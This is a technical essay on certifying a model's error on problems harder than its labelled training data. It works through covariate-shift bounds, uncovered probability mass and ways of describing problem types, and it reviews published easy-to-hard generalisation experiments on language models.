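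Much of the earlier theory assumed that the density ratio was bounded or known exactly. Liu and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled source and target problems. They first compare the target with a mixture of source and target, because that ratio is bounded; with an equal mixture, it is at most 2. They then cap the estimate at a level that depends on the sample size and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio. They prove that a learner using these weights approaches the correct function at a near-optimal rate under smoothness conditions.

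For the board's level 4, the ratio to an equal mixture is 0.30 ÷ 0.155 = 1.94, which converts back to 30. For level 5, it is exactly 2, which converts back to infinity. The theory excludes that case by assuming an ordinary density ratio exists. It also limits how often the ratio can be extreme by assuming that some power of it, higher than the square, has a finite average over the source.

A target can fail this condition even when the source covers it completely. Suppose difficulty is a number from 1 upwards, and the share of problems harder than x is 1/x³ in the source and 1/x in the target. Problems harder than 10 then make up 0.1% of the source and 10% of the target. Because the source covers the whole target, q is zero, but even the average squared weight is infinite. The residual mass is 7% at a cap of 30 and still 2% at a cap of 300.

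Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, measures this scarcity on a graded scale with a transfer function, which is the average, over target problems, of the source density raised to the power −γ. Low source density makes the average large, and it usually becomes infinite once γ is big enough. The value of γ at which this happens limits how fast a learner can improve with more labels, assuming that correct answers vary smoothly across problems.

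In the example with difficulties from 1 upwards, that value is 1/4 for labels from the source and 1/2 for labels from the target. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the guaranteed squared error takes about 16 times as many source labels, or four times as many target labels. If the target has any mass where the source density is zero, the average is infinite for every positive γ, and the theorem no longer guarantees that more source labels help. The guarantee still changes abruptly at zero density, but a source can be nearly useless well before its density reaches zero.

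### Bounds based on a class of rules

Another family of bounds uses total variation distance instead of density ratios. For a loss between 0 and M, the target risk is at most the source risk plus M times this distance. The board's source risk is 6.3%, so the bound is 56.3%. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) and *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) both state a version with twice that distance and reject it as too loose. The second paper adds that nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The residual mass r_B is also hard to estimate unless the problems fall into a manageable number of types.

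Their alternative is to look only at differences between source and target that could matter to some chosen class of rules, H, such as all straight-line boundaries. For yes-or-no problems, they prove that every rule h in the class satisfies

$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+D_H+\lambda.$$

D_H is the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on the target and how often they disagree on the source. In the paper's notation, it is half the HΔH-divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

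To prove the bound, let h* be the rule whose source and target errors add up to λ. If h gets a target problem wrong, either h* also gets it wrong or the two rules disagree on it. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most D_H. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus D_H plus λ.

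The board could estimate the source error from its labelled problems. If the class is simple enough, it could also estimate D_H from unlabelled problems, by searching for a rule that tells source problems from target problems. Finding the best rule exactly is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate it. But estimating λ requires target labels, because λ includes an error rate on the target. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small. The board could estimate every term of the full-loss bound without target labels, because M replaces the unknown losses.

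In the square example from Johansson and colleagues, suppose the class contains only rules based on horizontal position, such as the side rule. D_H and the side rule's source error are then both 0, but λ is 1. Adding the height rule to the class lowers λ to 0 and raises D_H to 1, because the two rules disagree on the whole target and nowhere on the source. The bound is 100% either way, but we can see this without target labels only with the larger class.

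The class-based bound can also be far better than the full-loss bound. Suppose the alternating points from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* now include 50 source and 50 target points, and the class consists of cutoff rules. The full-loss bound is 100% because q is 1. Two cutoff rules disagree only on the points between their cutoffs, where the numbers of source and target points differ by at most one, so D_H is 0.02. If some cutoff rule gives the right answer everywhere, λ is 0 and the target error is at most 2 percentage points above the source error. If all source points have the answer 0 and all target points the answer 1, λ is 0.98 and the bound is 100% again for a rule that fits the source. The labelled points are compatible with both cases, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumption about λ.

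*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) states that when the supports don't overlap, the divergence reaches its maximum and the bound offers "essentially no guarantee". This is true if the class can separate source from target, as the class with both rules can in the square. Cutoff rules can't separate source and target points that alternate, so the bound can still be informative in that case.

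The bound can also be vacuous when source and target are identical, if the class contains no good rule. In an example from Mansour and colleagues, the class has a single rule, and the bound adds twice its source error to its target error. A rule that gets 35% wrong on both therefore has a bound of 105%. Their version avoids the double counting and extends to other losses, but it still includes the target error of the best rule in the class.

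Bounds of this kind hold for every rule in the class at once. Mishra and Liu (2025) note in *ODD* that this often makes them vacuous in practice, when people want to know about one particular model. They build on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg, which trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the model being evaluated on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. The critic resembles the board's world B, in which every unseen answer is wrong, except that the critic must come from a limited class of rules. The guarantee assumes that the true answers are no worse for the evaluated model than the critic's answers.

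Where source and target overlap, the critic has to agree and disagree with the model on similar examples, which makes the limit too pessimistic. Mishra and Liu therefore reduce the reward for disagreeing there. They tested their method and Rosenfeld and Garg's on image datasets and one text dataset, aiming for limits that hold 99% of the time. When the critic used the model's final scores, Rosenfeld and Garg's limits were off by 15 points on average and held in 99% of cases, while Mishra and Liu's were off by 12 points and held in 93%. For models trained to make source and target look alike, both methods' limits failed about a quarter of the time.

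*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* gives a recent bound that remains well defined when the supports differ. The bound matches target problems with nearby source problems, then adds the distance between matched problems to the difference between their answers. Calculating the distances requires only unlabelled problems, but estimating the difference in answers requires both source and target labels, and the board has no labels for level 5.

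## Measuring how much of a harder test set is uncovered

The examination board could read q from its table because it had already sorted its problems into five levels. Sorting them by topic, number of solution steps or exact wording would have given different values of q for the same examination and labels.

Call the sorting rule a *description*, φ, and call the type to which it assigns a problem z. If P_φ(z) and Q_φ(z) are the shares of source and target problems of type z, the uncovered mass is

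$$q_\varphi\;=\;\sum_{z:\,P_\varphi(z)=0}Q_\varphi(z).$$

Merging two types can lower q but can't raise it, because the merged type is uncovered only if both of its parts were. Putting every problem into a single type gives q = 0 for any target, so a low q means little unless we know how the types were defined.

### Exact wording

At the opposite extreme, every distinct text is its own type. A question that differs from a labelled one by a single number then counts as new. Only the few target problems copied word for word are covered, so the bound is close to 100%.

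The bound can be far too pessimistic. Johansson and colleagues discuss a standard test in which a model trained on plain images of handwritten digits has to read digits laid over colour photographs. The source contains no colour images, so q is 1 if every distinct image counts as a type. Yet in earlier work, models trained only on the plain digits correctly read more than 55% of the digits laid over photographs.

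Topic labels can come close to this extreme too. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) sorts 14,056 research-level mathematics problems into 11 domains, 28 narrower subjects and 11,611 tags. If someone had labels for all but one of these problems, the remaining problem would almost certainly be covered when problems are grouped by domain, but uncovered at least 65% of the time when they are grouped by tag, assuming one tag per problem. There are only 2,445 more problems than tags, so at most 2,445 tags can have more than one problem, and at least 9,166 problems must be the only one with their tag.

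### Difficulty levels

MATH is a collection of 12,500 competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* treats levels 1 to 3 as easy, and at levels 4 and 5 it gives the model only the questions. It reports a ratio of roughly 1:2:2:3:3 for problems across the levels, which would make the uncovered share q 6/11, or 55%. EvalScope's *MATH-500*, a documentation page for a 500-problem subset, lists 43, 90, 105, 128 and 134 problems at the five levels. Levels 4 and 5 contain 262 of them, so q is 52.4%.

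We can partly check the subset against the full test set by comparing their shares of level 5 problems. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* reports 1,324 level 5 problems among the 5,000 in the full test set, or 26.5%, compared with 26.8% in the subset.

So about half of MATH is uncovered if labels stop at level 3. In the subset, q would be 73% if they stopped at level 2 and 27% if they stopped at level 4. These figures hold only if whoever assigned the levels applied the same standard throughout.

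Difficulty levels also depend on the collection of problems. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to rate the difficulty of mathematics problems from 1 to 10. On that scale, problems from the AMC and AIME, American school competitions that supplied many of the MATH problems, occupy levels 1 to 6, and the hardest olympiad problems are at 10. A source containing all five levels of MATH could therefore have nothing from the top of the wider scale. A language model can rate even a problem that nobody has solved, although its rating may be wrong.

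### Number of steps

In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on short artificial problems and tested them on longer ones. The chain problems are arithmetic stories in which each step uses the result of the one before. In the part-whole problems, the model has to find the total of several quantities. In the logic puzzles, some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth, and the model has to work out who is lying.

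| Problems | Measure of difficulty | Training range | Harder test range | q if every value is equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Inference steps | 1–5 | 6–18 | 72% |
| Part-whole | Stated facts | 2–10 | 11–19 | 50% |
| Logic puzzles | Characters | 3–6 | 7–10 | 50% |

The last column assumes a test that mixes both ranges. On the harder test range alone, q is 1, because the researchers chose it to share no values with the training range.

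In the part-whole problems, q depends on what counts as a step. Mordig and colleagues treat the whole addition as one inference step, however many quantities it involves. All the harder problems are therefore covered when measured by inference steps, so q is 0, but q is 1 when they are measured by stated facts. A solver who added the numbers two at a time would count the steps differently.

Counting the steps in a problem's solution requires having the solution. The program that writes an artificial problem also supplies its solution, but somebody has to produce one for a real problem, and people lack solutions they trust for the hard ones. The board could ask a model to estimate the number of steps, but then q would depend on the model's estimates.

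### Required skills

Another description lists the skills that a problem requires and counts the problem as covered if each skill occurs somewhere in the labelled data. Even when most skills are covered, long problems are likely to need one that isn't. If each of 20 steps independently uses a covered skill with probability 0.95, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, so 64% of problems contain at least one uncovered step. That share is 23% for five-step problems and 92% for 50-step problems. To keep it at 5% for 20-step problems, 99.7% of steps would have to use covered skills.

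The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. Suppose again that 5% of all steps use uncovered skills. If those steps are concentrated in the same problems, q could be as low as 5%. If every 20-step problem contains exactly one, q is 100%. The board therefore has to count the problems that contain an uncovered step, because the share of uncovered steps doesn't determine q.

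Describing problems by required skill also means assuming that a model that can use each skill separately can combine them. The chain problems test this assumption, because the same rules of inference solve both the short and the long ones. q is therefore 0 for the harder test when problems are described by the skills they require.

### Ten bins based on models' results

Kordi and colleagues calculated their difficulty estimates with the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each language model an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, β, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

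$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. They fitted these numbers to public leaderboard results, sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal-sized bins. Then they trained models on one bin at a time.

If the target is spread equally across all ten bins and only one has labels, q is 0.9. This value depends only on the number of bins, so it would be 0.67 with three bins and 0.99 with 100.

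Their MATH dataset contains 1,324 problems, the same number as level 5 of the full test set, so all ten bins probably lie within level 5. If so, when problems are described by level, one labelled bin covers the other nine, and q would be 0 instead of 0.9.

How well these estimates agree with human measures varies by dataset. Their rank correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH. If the MATH problems are all from level 5, their narrow range may partly explain the low correlation. Using two measures instead of one can raise q. For example, suppose two measures are unrelated and labels exist only for problems in the easier half on both. Either measure alone gives q = 0.5, but using both gives q = 0.75 because only a quarter of the problems are easy on both.

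Kordi and colleagues could place hard problems in bins because their datasets come with answer keys. Fitting the Rasch model requires knowing which answers were right, so the board couldn't use it for level 5.

### Shares in real use

Experimenters or dataset compilers chose these values of q. The 52% share of hard problems in MATH-500 is not evidence that 52% of the questions people ask a deployed model are hard.

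The figures in *ResearchMath-14K* come closer to describing naturally occurring problems. In May 2026, 8% of its problems were solved, 59% were open, 15% were partially solved and 18% had unknown status. If only solved problems have trusted answers, 92% of the collection lacks them. But the problems come from documents that the compilers gathered, so the figures don't show what mathematicians ask AI systems either. A problem without an answer can also still be covered. If problems are described only by domain, an open geometry problem is covered as long as some geometry problem has been solved.

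The operator of a deployed system could estimate q from a random sample of users' requests, just as the board can from unlabelled examination problems. Sorting uncovered requests into familiar types could make the upper bound too low. For example, if 10% of requests are uncovered but the sorter files three in ten of those under familiar types, the measured q would be 7%. Mistaking familiar requests for uncovered ones only loosens the bound, so it is safer to count doubtful cases as uncovered.

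### The cost of a coarse description

The school in the first example treated all quadratics as one type. The source error on quadratics was 9%, quadratics made up 40% of the target, and the full-loss bound was 15%. Now suppose every quadratic in the homework factorises neatly, but half of the quadratics pupils ask about have awkward coefficients.

If the school splits quadratics into two types, the awkward ones become uncovered and q rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The covered types then contribute 0.002 + 0.012 + 0.018 = 0.032, so the bound is 0.30 + 0.032 = 0.332, or 33.2%. If the school keeps quadratics as one type, it still reports a bound of 15%, but the model's error rate on the quadratics pupils ask about may no longer be 9%.

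Johansson and colleagues add a term to their bound for this problem, which they call the *excess target information loss*, η. In their setting the model sees only the description, so within a type the correct answers can vary but the model's output can't. A language model reads the whole problem, so its output can vary as well. To allow for both, let L_P(z) and L_Q(z) be the model's average loss on source and target problems of type z. The target risk then satisfies

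$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;\sum_{z:\,P_\varphi(z)>0}Q_\varphi(z)\,L_P(z)\;+\;q_\varphi M\;+\;\eta,$$

$$\eta\;=\;\sum_{z:\,P_\varphi(z)>0}Q_\varphi(z)\,\big(L_Q(z)-L_P(z)\big).$$

The first two terms are the full-loss bound the school computes. The third corrects for using source error rates instead of target ones. Johansson and colleagues call it unobservable because calculating it requires target labels. It can be nonzero even when covariate shift holds for the full text, because source and target may contain different mixes of problems within a type.

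If the model fails every awkward quadratic, its error on pupils' quadratics is 54.5%, and η is 0.40 × (0.545 − 0.09) = 0.182. Adding this to the 15% gives 33.2%, the same as the bound with two types. The coarse description therefore leaves the worst case unchanged and only moves 18.2 points from a charge that the school can see to η, which the school has to assume is zero.

The term is zero if the description preserves all the information in the problem. It can also be zero if the lost information matters equally in source and target. Johansson and colleagues note that the term could be negative but don't expect this in practice. They conjecture that, under suitable smoothness assumptions, it is larger for descriptions that lose more information.

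In the chain problems, η can be very large. After training, one of the small models that Mordig and colleagues tested averaged about 4% error on problems with one to five steps and 73% on those with eleven or more. For a target containing only the longer problems, the skills description would give q = 0 and a bound of 4%, leaving η at 69 points.

### Why a detailed description leaves little overlap

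Describing problems in more detail makes it more plausible that problems of the same type have the same error rate, but it also leaves less overlap between source and target. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains the same trade-off in studies of medical and social programmes. Recording more about each person makes it more likely that treated and untreated people with the same record are comparable, but it also makes it easier to predict from the record who received the treatment.

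In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) analyze how restrictive the overlap assumption becomes as the number of recorded features grows. They study *strict overlap*, which requires each person's chance of treatment, given their recorded features, to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. This is equivalent to limits on the density ratio between the treated and untreated groups.

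For source and target problems, only the upper limit matters. Suppose no weight Q(x)/P(x) exceeds B, and each problem has p features that are uncorrelated in the source, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Their argument then limits the average gap between the features' source and target means:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\big|\mu_Q^{(k)}-\mu_P^{(k)}\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{B-1}{p}}.$$

The weights average 1 over the source and never exceed B, so their average square is at most B and their variance at most B − 1. This bound limits how far the weights can shift the features' means in total, so the more features there are, the less each mean can shift on average.

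If the largest weight is 30, as at the board's level 4, the average gap can be at most 0.54 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.054 for 10,000. A hard examination that differed from the labelled problems by 0.1 standard deviations on each of 10,000 such features would exceed the limit, even though the difference would be too small to notice on any single feature.

The limit need not shrink if the features are strongly correlated. Features related to difficulty may be, since harder problems could have longer statements, more symbols and longer solutions. Thousands of features may behave like a handful if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation.

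The result concerns bounded weights, not q, which can stay at 0 while the weights grow without limit. If the features eventually separate source from target almost perfectly, the charge under any fixed weight cap approaches full loss.

The board can check for this trouble without target labels by training a classifier to tell source problems from target problems. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of cases with at least a chance c of belonging to each group cannot exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by c. If a classifier is right 99% of the time on an equal mixture of source and target problems, at most 10% of the problems have between a 10% and a 90% chance of being from the target.

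They also describe simplifying assumptions under which a coarse summary is enough. For the board, one such assumption is that source and target have the same mix of problems within each type and differ only in how common the types are. Another is that the model's error rate is the same for every problem within a type. Either assumption would make η zero. The board could find evidence against the first by training a classifier to tell source problems from target problems within a single type, since success would show that the mixes differ. Checking the second on the target would require target labels.

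### Why a sample cannot certify support

Strictly, the support contains every problem the source could produce, including those that haven't appeared in the labelled sample. If each problem is described by its exact wording, nobody can tell from a realistic sample how large the support is.

Suppose there are a trillion possible wordings, all equally common in the target. One source draws evenly from all of them, and another draws evenly from a half chosen at random. The value of q is 0 for the first source and 0.5 for the second. In a sample of 10,000 labelled problems, the chance of a repeated wording is at most about one in 10,000 for either source. Without repeats, the sample looks the same for both sources, so we can't use it to distinguish the two values of q.

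Statistical tests can find evidence against overlap, but they can't establish it. In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues construct an upper confidence limit on how far people's chances of treatment stay from 0 and 1. They compare 185 people in a job-training programme with two other groups. With 2,490 people from an observational study, the limit was 1.8%, although 6.9% of the combined group had received training. So for some kinds of people, training was either much rarer than average or almost certain. With the 260 people in the control group of a randomised experiment, the limit was 48.3%, which gives no evidence against overlap. Lei and colleagues warn that a high limit doesn't by itself imply sufficient overlap. In the experiment, the reason to believe in overlap is that the experimenters assigned training at random.

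It is hard to estimate how much a sample has missed, even without a shift from source to target. The usual estimate of the probability that the next problem will be of an unseen type is the Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of the sample whose type occurs exactly once. (This calculation gave at least 65% for the tags.) Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can estimate this probability with small proportional error for every distribution, however large the sample. In their proof, two distributions can produce identical samples even though their unseen probabilities are in the ratio 7 to 5.

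The theorem doesn't rule out estimates that are accurate to within a percentage point. It guarantees only that the proportional error will exceed 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%. Good and Turing's method achieves small proportional error when there are enough rare types, as when frequencies follow a power law. But the method predicts further draws from the same distribution. If the target gives more weight to unseen types than the source does, the labelled sample can't show how much more, and the board needs unlabelled target problems to find out.

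Fixing a short list of types in advance removes most of this difficulty. One labelled problem at level 4 proves that level 4 is in the support. If a level has no labelled problems, the board can assume full loss on it, which is safe even if the source would eventually have produced one. The bound still needs η, because counting a level as covered after seeing one labelled problem assumes that the rest of the level resembles the labelled part.

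## How models really do on problems harder than their training data

The full-loss bound assumes that a model gets every uncovered problem wrong. Researchers can test this assumption on hard problems that have answer keys. They train or check a model using only the answers to easy problems, then count its errors on the hard ones. In the experiments below, error on the hard problems ranges from 2% to almost 100%.

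### The optimistic results of 2024

Hase and colleagues compared a language model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples, hard examples or none at all. They summarised the comparison in one ratio:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with easy examples}-\text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with hard examples}-\text{accuracy with none}}.$$

The ratio is 100% if easy examples help as much as hard ones and 0% if they don't help. It was usually between 70% and 100% on science questions, mathematics word problems and trivia.

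This result is useful to anyone with few labeled hard questions, but the ratio doesn't measure how often the model was wrong. If accuracy on hard questions were 30% without examples and 40% with either easy or hard examples, the ratio would be 100% even though the model still got 60% of the hard questions wrong.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used the MATH competition problems, with answers only for difficulty levels 1 to 3. Llemma-34B, a language model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.2% of the MATH-500 test after training on worked solutions to the easy levels, and 35.4% after training on all five. Accuracy rose to 52.5% when a second model, trained to judge solutions to easy problems, scored 1,024 candidate solutions to each test problem, including the hard ones. This method is based on the idea that judging a solution is easier than finding one.

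The test contains 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. Even if the system solved all the easy ones, it must also have solved about 25 of the hard ones to reach 52.5%, so charging full loss on the hard problems overstated its error on them. We can't determine by how much from the overall score.

### Smaller gains at larger gaps

Kordi and colleagues argue that both papers may have overestimated how well training transfers from easy problems to hard ones. They used six datasets and seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on only one of ten difficulty bins and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after training.

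The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap grew. At large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of examination questions, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins but not much with the harder half. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any bin changed almost nothing. On the word problems in GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across bins, but Llama models mostly didn't.

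Much of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "hard". A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving falls in the hardest bin for models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A postgraduate question about depositing thin films falls in the easiest bin of its dataset. A test set that people consider hard will therefore include many problems that are easy for models, which makes transfer look better. Ten bins also allow larger gaps in difficulty than the two or three groups in earlier work. Hase and colleagues had already noticed that performance may start to decline when the gap is large enough, so the newer study mainly changes the estimate of how far the gains extend.

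Neither result shows whether it is realistic to assume full loss on problems harder than the training data. A model can do worse than before training and still get many hard problems right. But sorting problems by how often models fail them pushes the hardest bin towards full loss, because that bin holds the problems they fail most. Under the Rasch model that Kordi and colleagues used, a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty is 3 units above its ability.

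### Just beyond the training range

Mordig and colleagues allow a more direct test because they report accuracy on their artificial problems at each difficulty level. On the chain problems, Llama 3.2 1B, trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers, reached 90% accuracy at five steps, the longest problems in its training. Its accuracy was still 87% at six steps, but fell to 60% at ten and averaged 27% from 11 to 18.

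So accuracy did not drop sharply at the edge of the support. A bound that assumes 100% error at six steps overestimated the error by 87 points, but extrapolating from the training range would have overestimated accuracy on longer problems. If every step had the same chance of failing, 90% accuracy at five steps would imply about 74% on problems with 11 to 18 steps, far above the actual 27%. Accuracy fell much less for the larger Llama 3.2 3B, from 98% at five steps to 87% at 11 to 18.

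The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning generally improved accuracy beyond the training range when a model had some initial skill. Training models to imitate worked solutions sometimes made them worse at the harder part-whole problems and logic puzzles. Kordi and colleagues used only imitation, which may be one reason for their poorer results. Presenting the easy problems in order of difficulty made no consistent difference.

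Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, ran a similar experiment on four subjects from MATH. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on all five levels. The smallest model got 90% of the problems at levels 4 and 5 wrong, and the largest got 67% wrong.

When Yadav and colleagues added levels 4 and 5 to the reinforcement learning, the largest model's error on those levels rose slightly, to 69%, so a lack of hard training problems doesn't explain these models' failures. The researchers suggest that models this small rarely solve a hard problem and so seldom get a reward to learn from. They expect the pattern to reverse for much larger models.

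Some of the errors were also unfinished solutions. The marking program could find no answer in up to a fifth of the smallest model's responses to level 5 problems. The two larger models averaged nearly 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per level 5 problem. Kordi and colleagues used only level 5 MATH problems and stopped their models after 256 tokens, which could have cut off correct solutions.

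### Tasks where the full charge is nearly right

In some tasks, accuracy does fall almost to zero. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms are active and 0 otherwise. A model is given the terms found so far and 32 input-output examples. To find the next term, it has to cancel the effect of the known terms, then work out which three of twelve variables explain what is left. The number of known terms is the depth of the problem. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

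At depth 15, without any tools, the commercial model Sol 5.6 solved ten problems out of ten and Opus 4.8 solved six. At depth 127, each solved three out of 100. At depth 255, Sol solved one and Opus none. But when the same models could write and run code, both solved all ten problems at depth 15, and at depth 255 Opus solved 49 out of 50 and Sol 44. (Server errors account for four of Sol's six failures.)

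Koplow and colleagues also disabled code execution partway through a problem. Two smaller models had just completed a step at depth 31 by running a program. At depth 32 they could still see the program and its output but could not run anything, and their accuracy fell to 0.4% or less. An error rate measured with tools is therefore weak evidence of how the same model performs without them, even one step later.

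*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a milder version of this contrast. On tasks such as tracking permutations and simulating circuits, models reasoning in words had accuracies of 17–45%, while models using tools had accuracies of 77–95%. Writing out the reasoning can also help. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), models that answered directly lost accuracy quickly on problems longer than those in training, while models that wrote out their steps did not.

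How quickly accuracy falls depends on the task. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models on three kinds of sequential reasoning. On two of them, the strongest models kept between 92% and 99% of their accuracy with each added step. Compounded over 50 steps, those rates give accuracies of about 2% and 61%. On the third, chains of social relationships, every model collapsed beyond five steps, and the best fell to 50% accuracy at about 4.7 steps.

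A model whose accuracy collapses on harder problems can still get some of them right. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), some models fell to random guessing within three or four reasoning steps on one dataset. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so assigning full loss to those questions would give about twice the model's actual error.

### Success with no overlap at all

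In an older example, Johansson and colleagues discuss an image-recognition test with digits over photographs. The bound on error is 100%, but models trained only on plain digits read more than 55% of the target images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Training on unlabelled colour images as well raised accuracy above 80%, and adding labels for them raised it above 95%. Johansson and colleagues take this as evidence that some description of the images is common to both sets and still identifies the digit.

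Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a language test with the same gap in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, and divided the facts among simulated experts. They trained a small Llama model on the experts' writing, then tested it on questions that combined facts from two experts. None of these combinations appeared in training. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names occur together.

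When the model named the linking person or place before answering, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the question into two familiar ones, since some expert had written about each of the two facts. So whether the question counts as uncovered depends on whether we look at the whole question or each step of the answer.

### The bound beside the observed error

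The table compares the full-loss bound with the error measured against the hidden answers. For the chain, part-whole and hidden-formula problems, the target weights every tested level equally. For MATH, the target is the actual mix of test problems. Nobody trained Sol or Opus on the formulas, so the table treats only their answers at depth 15 as marked.

| Test | Model | q | Full-loss bound | Observed error, whole target | Observed error, uncovered part |
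|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain problems (Mordig and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | 72% | 73% | 42% | 56% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 72% | 73% | 7% | 10% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 72% | 75% | 45% | 58% |
| | Qwen3 1.7B | 72% | 72% | 13% | 18% |
| Part-whole problems (Mordig and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 52% | 17% | 31% |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 51% | 5% | 10% |
| | Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 53% | 20% | 34% |
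| MATH, four subjects (Yadav and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 84% | 79% | 90% |
| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51% | 75% | 62% | 74% |
| | Qwen2.5 3B | 51% | 70% | 53% | 67% |
| Hidden formulas (Koplow and colleagues) | Sol 5.6, no tools | 67% | 67% | 65% | 98% |
| | Sol 5.6, running code | 67% | 67% | 4% | 6% |
| | Opus 4.8, no tools | 67% | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| | Opus 4.8, running code | 67% | 67% | 1% | 2% |
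| Digits over photographs (Johansson and colleagues) | Plain digits only | 100% | 100% | under 45% | under 45% |
| | With unlabelled colour images | 100% | 100% | under 20% | under 20% |
| Combined fictional facts (Abreu and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B, direct answer | 100% | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B, naming the link | 100% | 100% | under 40% | under 40% |

The bound is never below the observed error, which is almost guaranteed because the covered part of each bound comes from the same test problems as the observed error. The table does show how loose the bound is. Error on the uncovered part reaches 90% in only three of the 18 rows and is below 50% in ten, so the full charge is too high on average in these experiments. That average has little meaning, though, because researchers chose the tasks, in some cases to make models fail.

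A fixed discount, such as charging half of q, would not be safe either. Sol's results at depth 15 were the same with and without code, ten out of ten, so the bound is 67% in both cases. The actual errors were 4% and 65%. (Ten problems are also very few. With no errors in ten, the 95% upper limit on the error rate at depth 15 is still 26%.)

Low error on the easy problems doesn't reliably predict low error on the hard ones. Llama 3.2 1B got 3% of the covered part-whole problems wrong, but 31% of the uncovered ones.

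### What pretraining may already have supplied

Language models are pretrained on a huge amount of text before they are trained on a set of easy problems, so "trained on levels 1 to 3" describes only the last stage of their training. The pretraining text may include hard problems with solutions, and the MATH problems have been public since 2021. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such overlap for their own test questions, and that doing so would require questions collected after all the models' pretraining had ended.

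The model may have learned to solve the hard problems from the easy examples, or it may already have had the necessary skills and the examples only prompted it to use them. Hase and colleagues favour the second explanation. Some of their best evidence is that eight or ten examples in a prompt were often enough, since ten school questions are too few to teach college science. If they are right, we can learn little from the results about problems unlike anything in the pretraining text.

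Alternatively, the model may learn a general method from the easy problems and apply it to harder ones. Artificial problems are better evidence for this, because a program generates new ones. We can also compare each model's error rate before and after training. On part-whole problems with 11 to 19 facts, Llama 3.2 1B had an error rate of 99% before training and 31% after training on problems with at most ten. This drop exaggerates what it learned about addition, because the untrained model often failed to follow the answer format. Qwen3 1.7B improved much less. On chain problems with 6 to 18 steps, its error rate was 23% before it trained on any chain problems and 18% afterwards, so most of its success did not come from the easy labels.

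Both explanations are probably partly right, in proportions that vary by model and task. Testing on newly invented problems doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because models can still learn the necessary skills in pretraining. The random formulas that Koplow and colleagues generated were new to every model, but Sol and Opus had certainly been trained on a lot of code.

The bound is the same whichever explanation is right. Its source distribution is the set of problems on which somebody has measured the model's errors, and pretraining on text about olympiad problems doesn't add to that set. The explanation matters when we use these experiments to guess the error on other uncovered problems. The experiments are a better guide for school and competition mathematics, where published solutions are plentiful, than for a research question that nobody has written about.

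### Hard problems that nobody can label

Every error rate in the table required an answer key. For the artificial problems, a program wrote the answer along with the question, and for MATH, people had already solved the problems. But nobody can reliably mark the examination board's levels 4 and 5, and the features that make those problems hard to mark may be missing from the problems in these experiments.

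One likely difference is that a longer chain problem needs more of the same steps, whereas a research problem may need an idea that no easier problem contains. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. Training on easy planning problems improved performance on harder ones of the same form with every method except plain imitation, but the benefit was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different form. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), training on deeper problems increased the depth that models could handle, but that training requires correct answers to the deeper problems.

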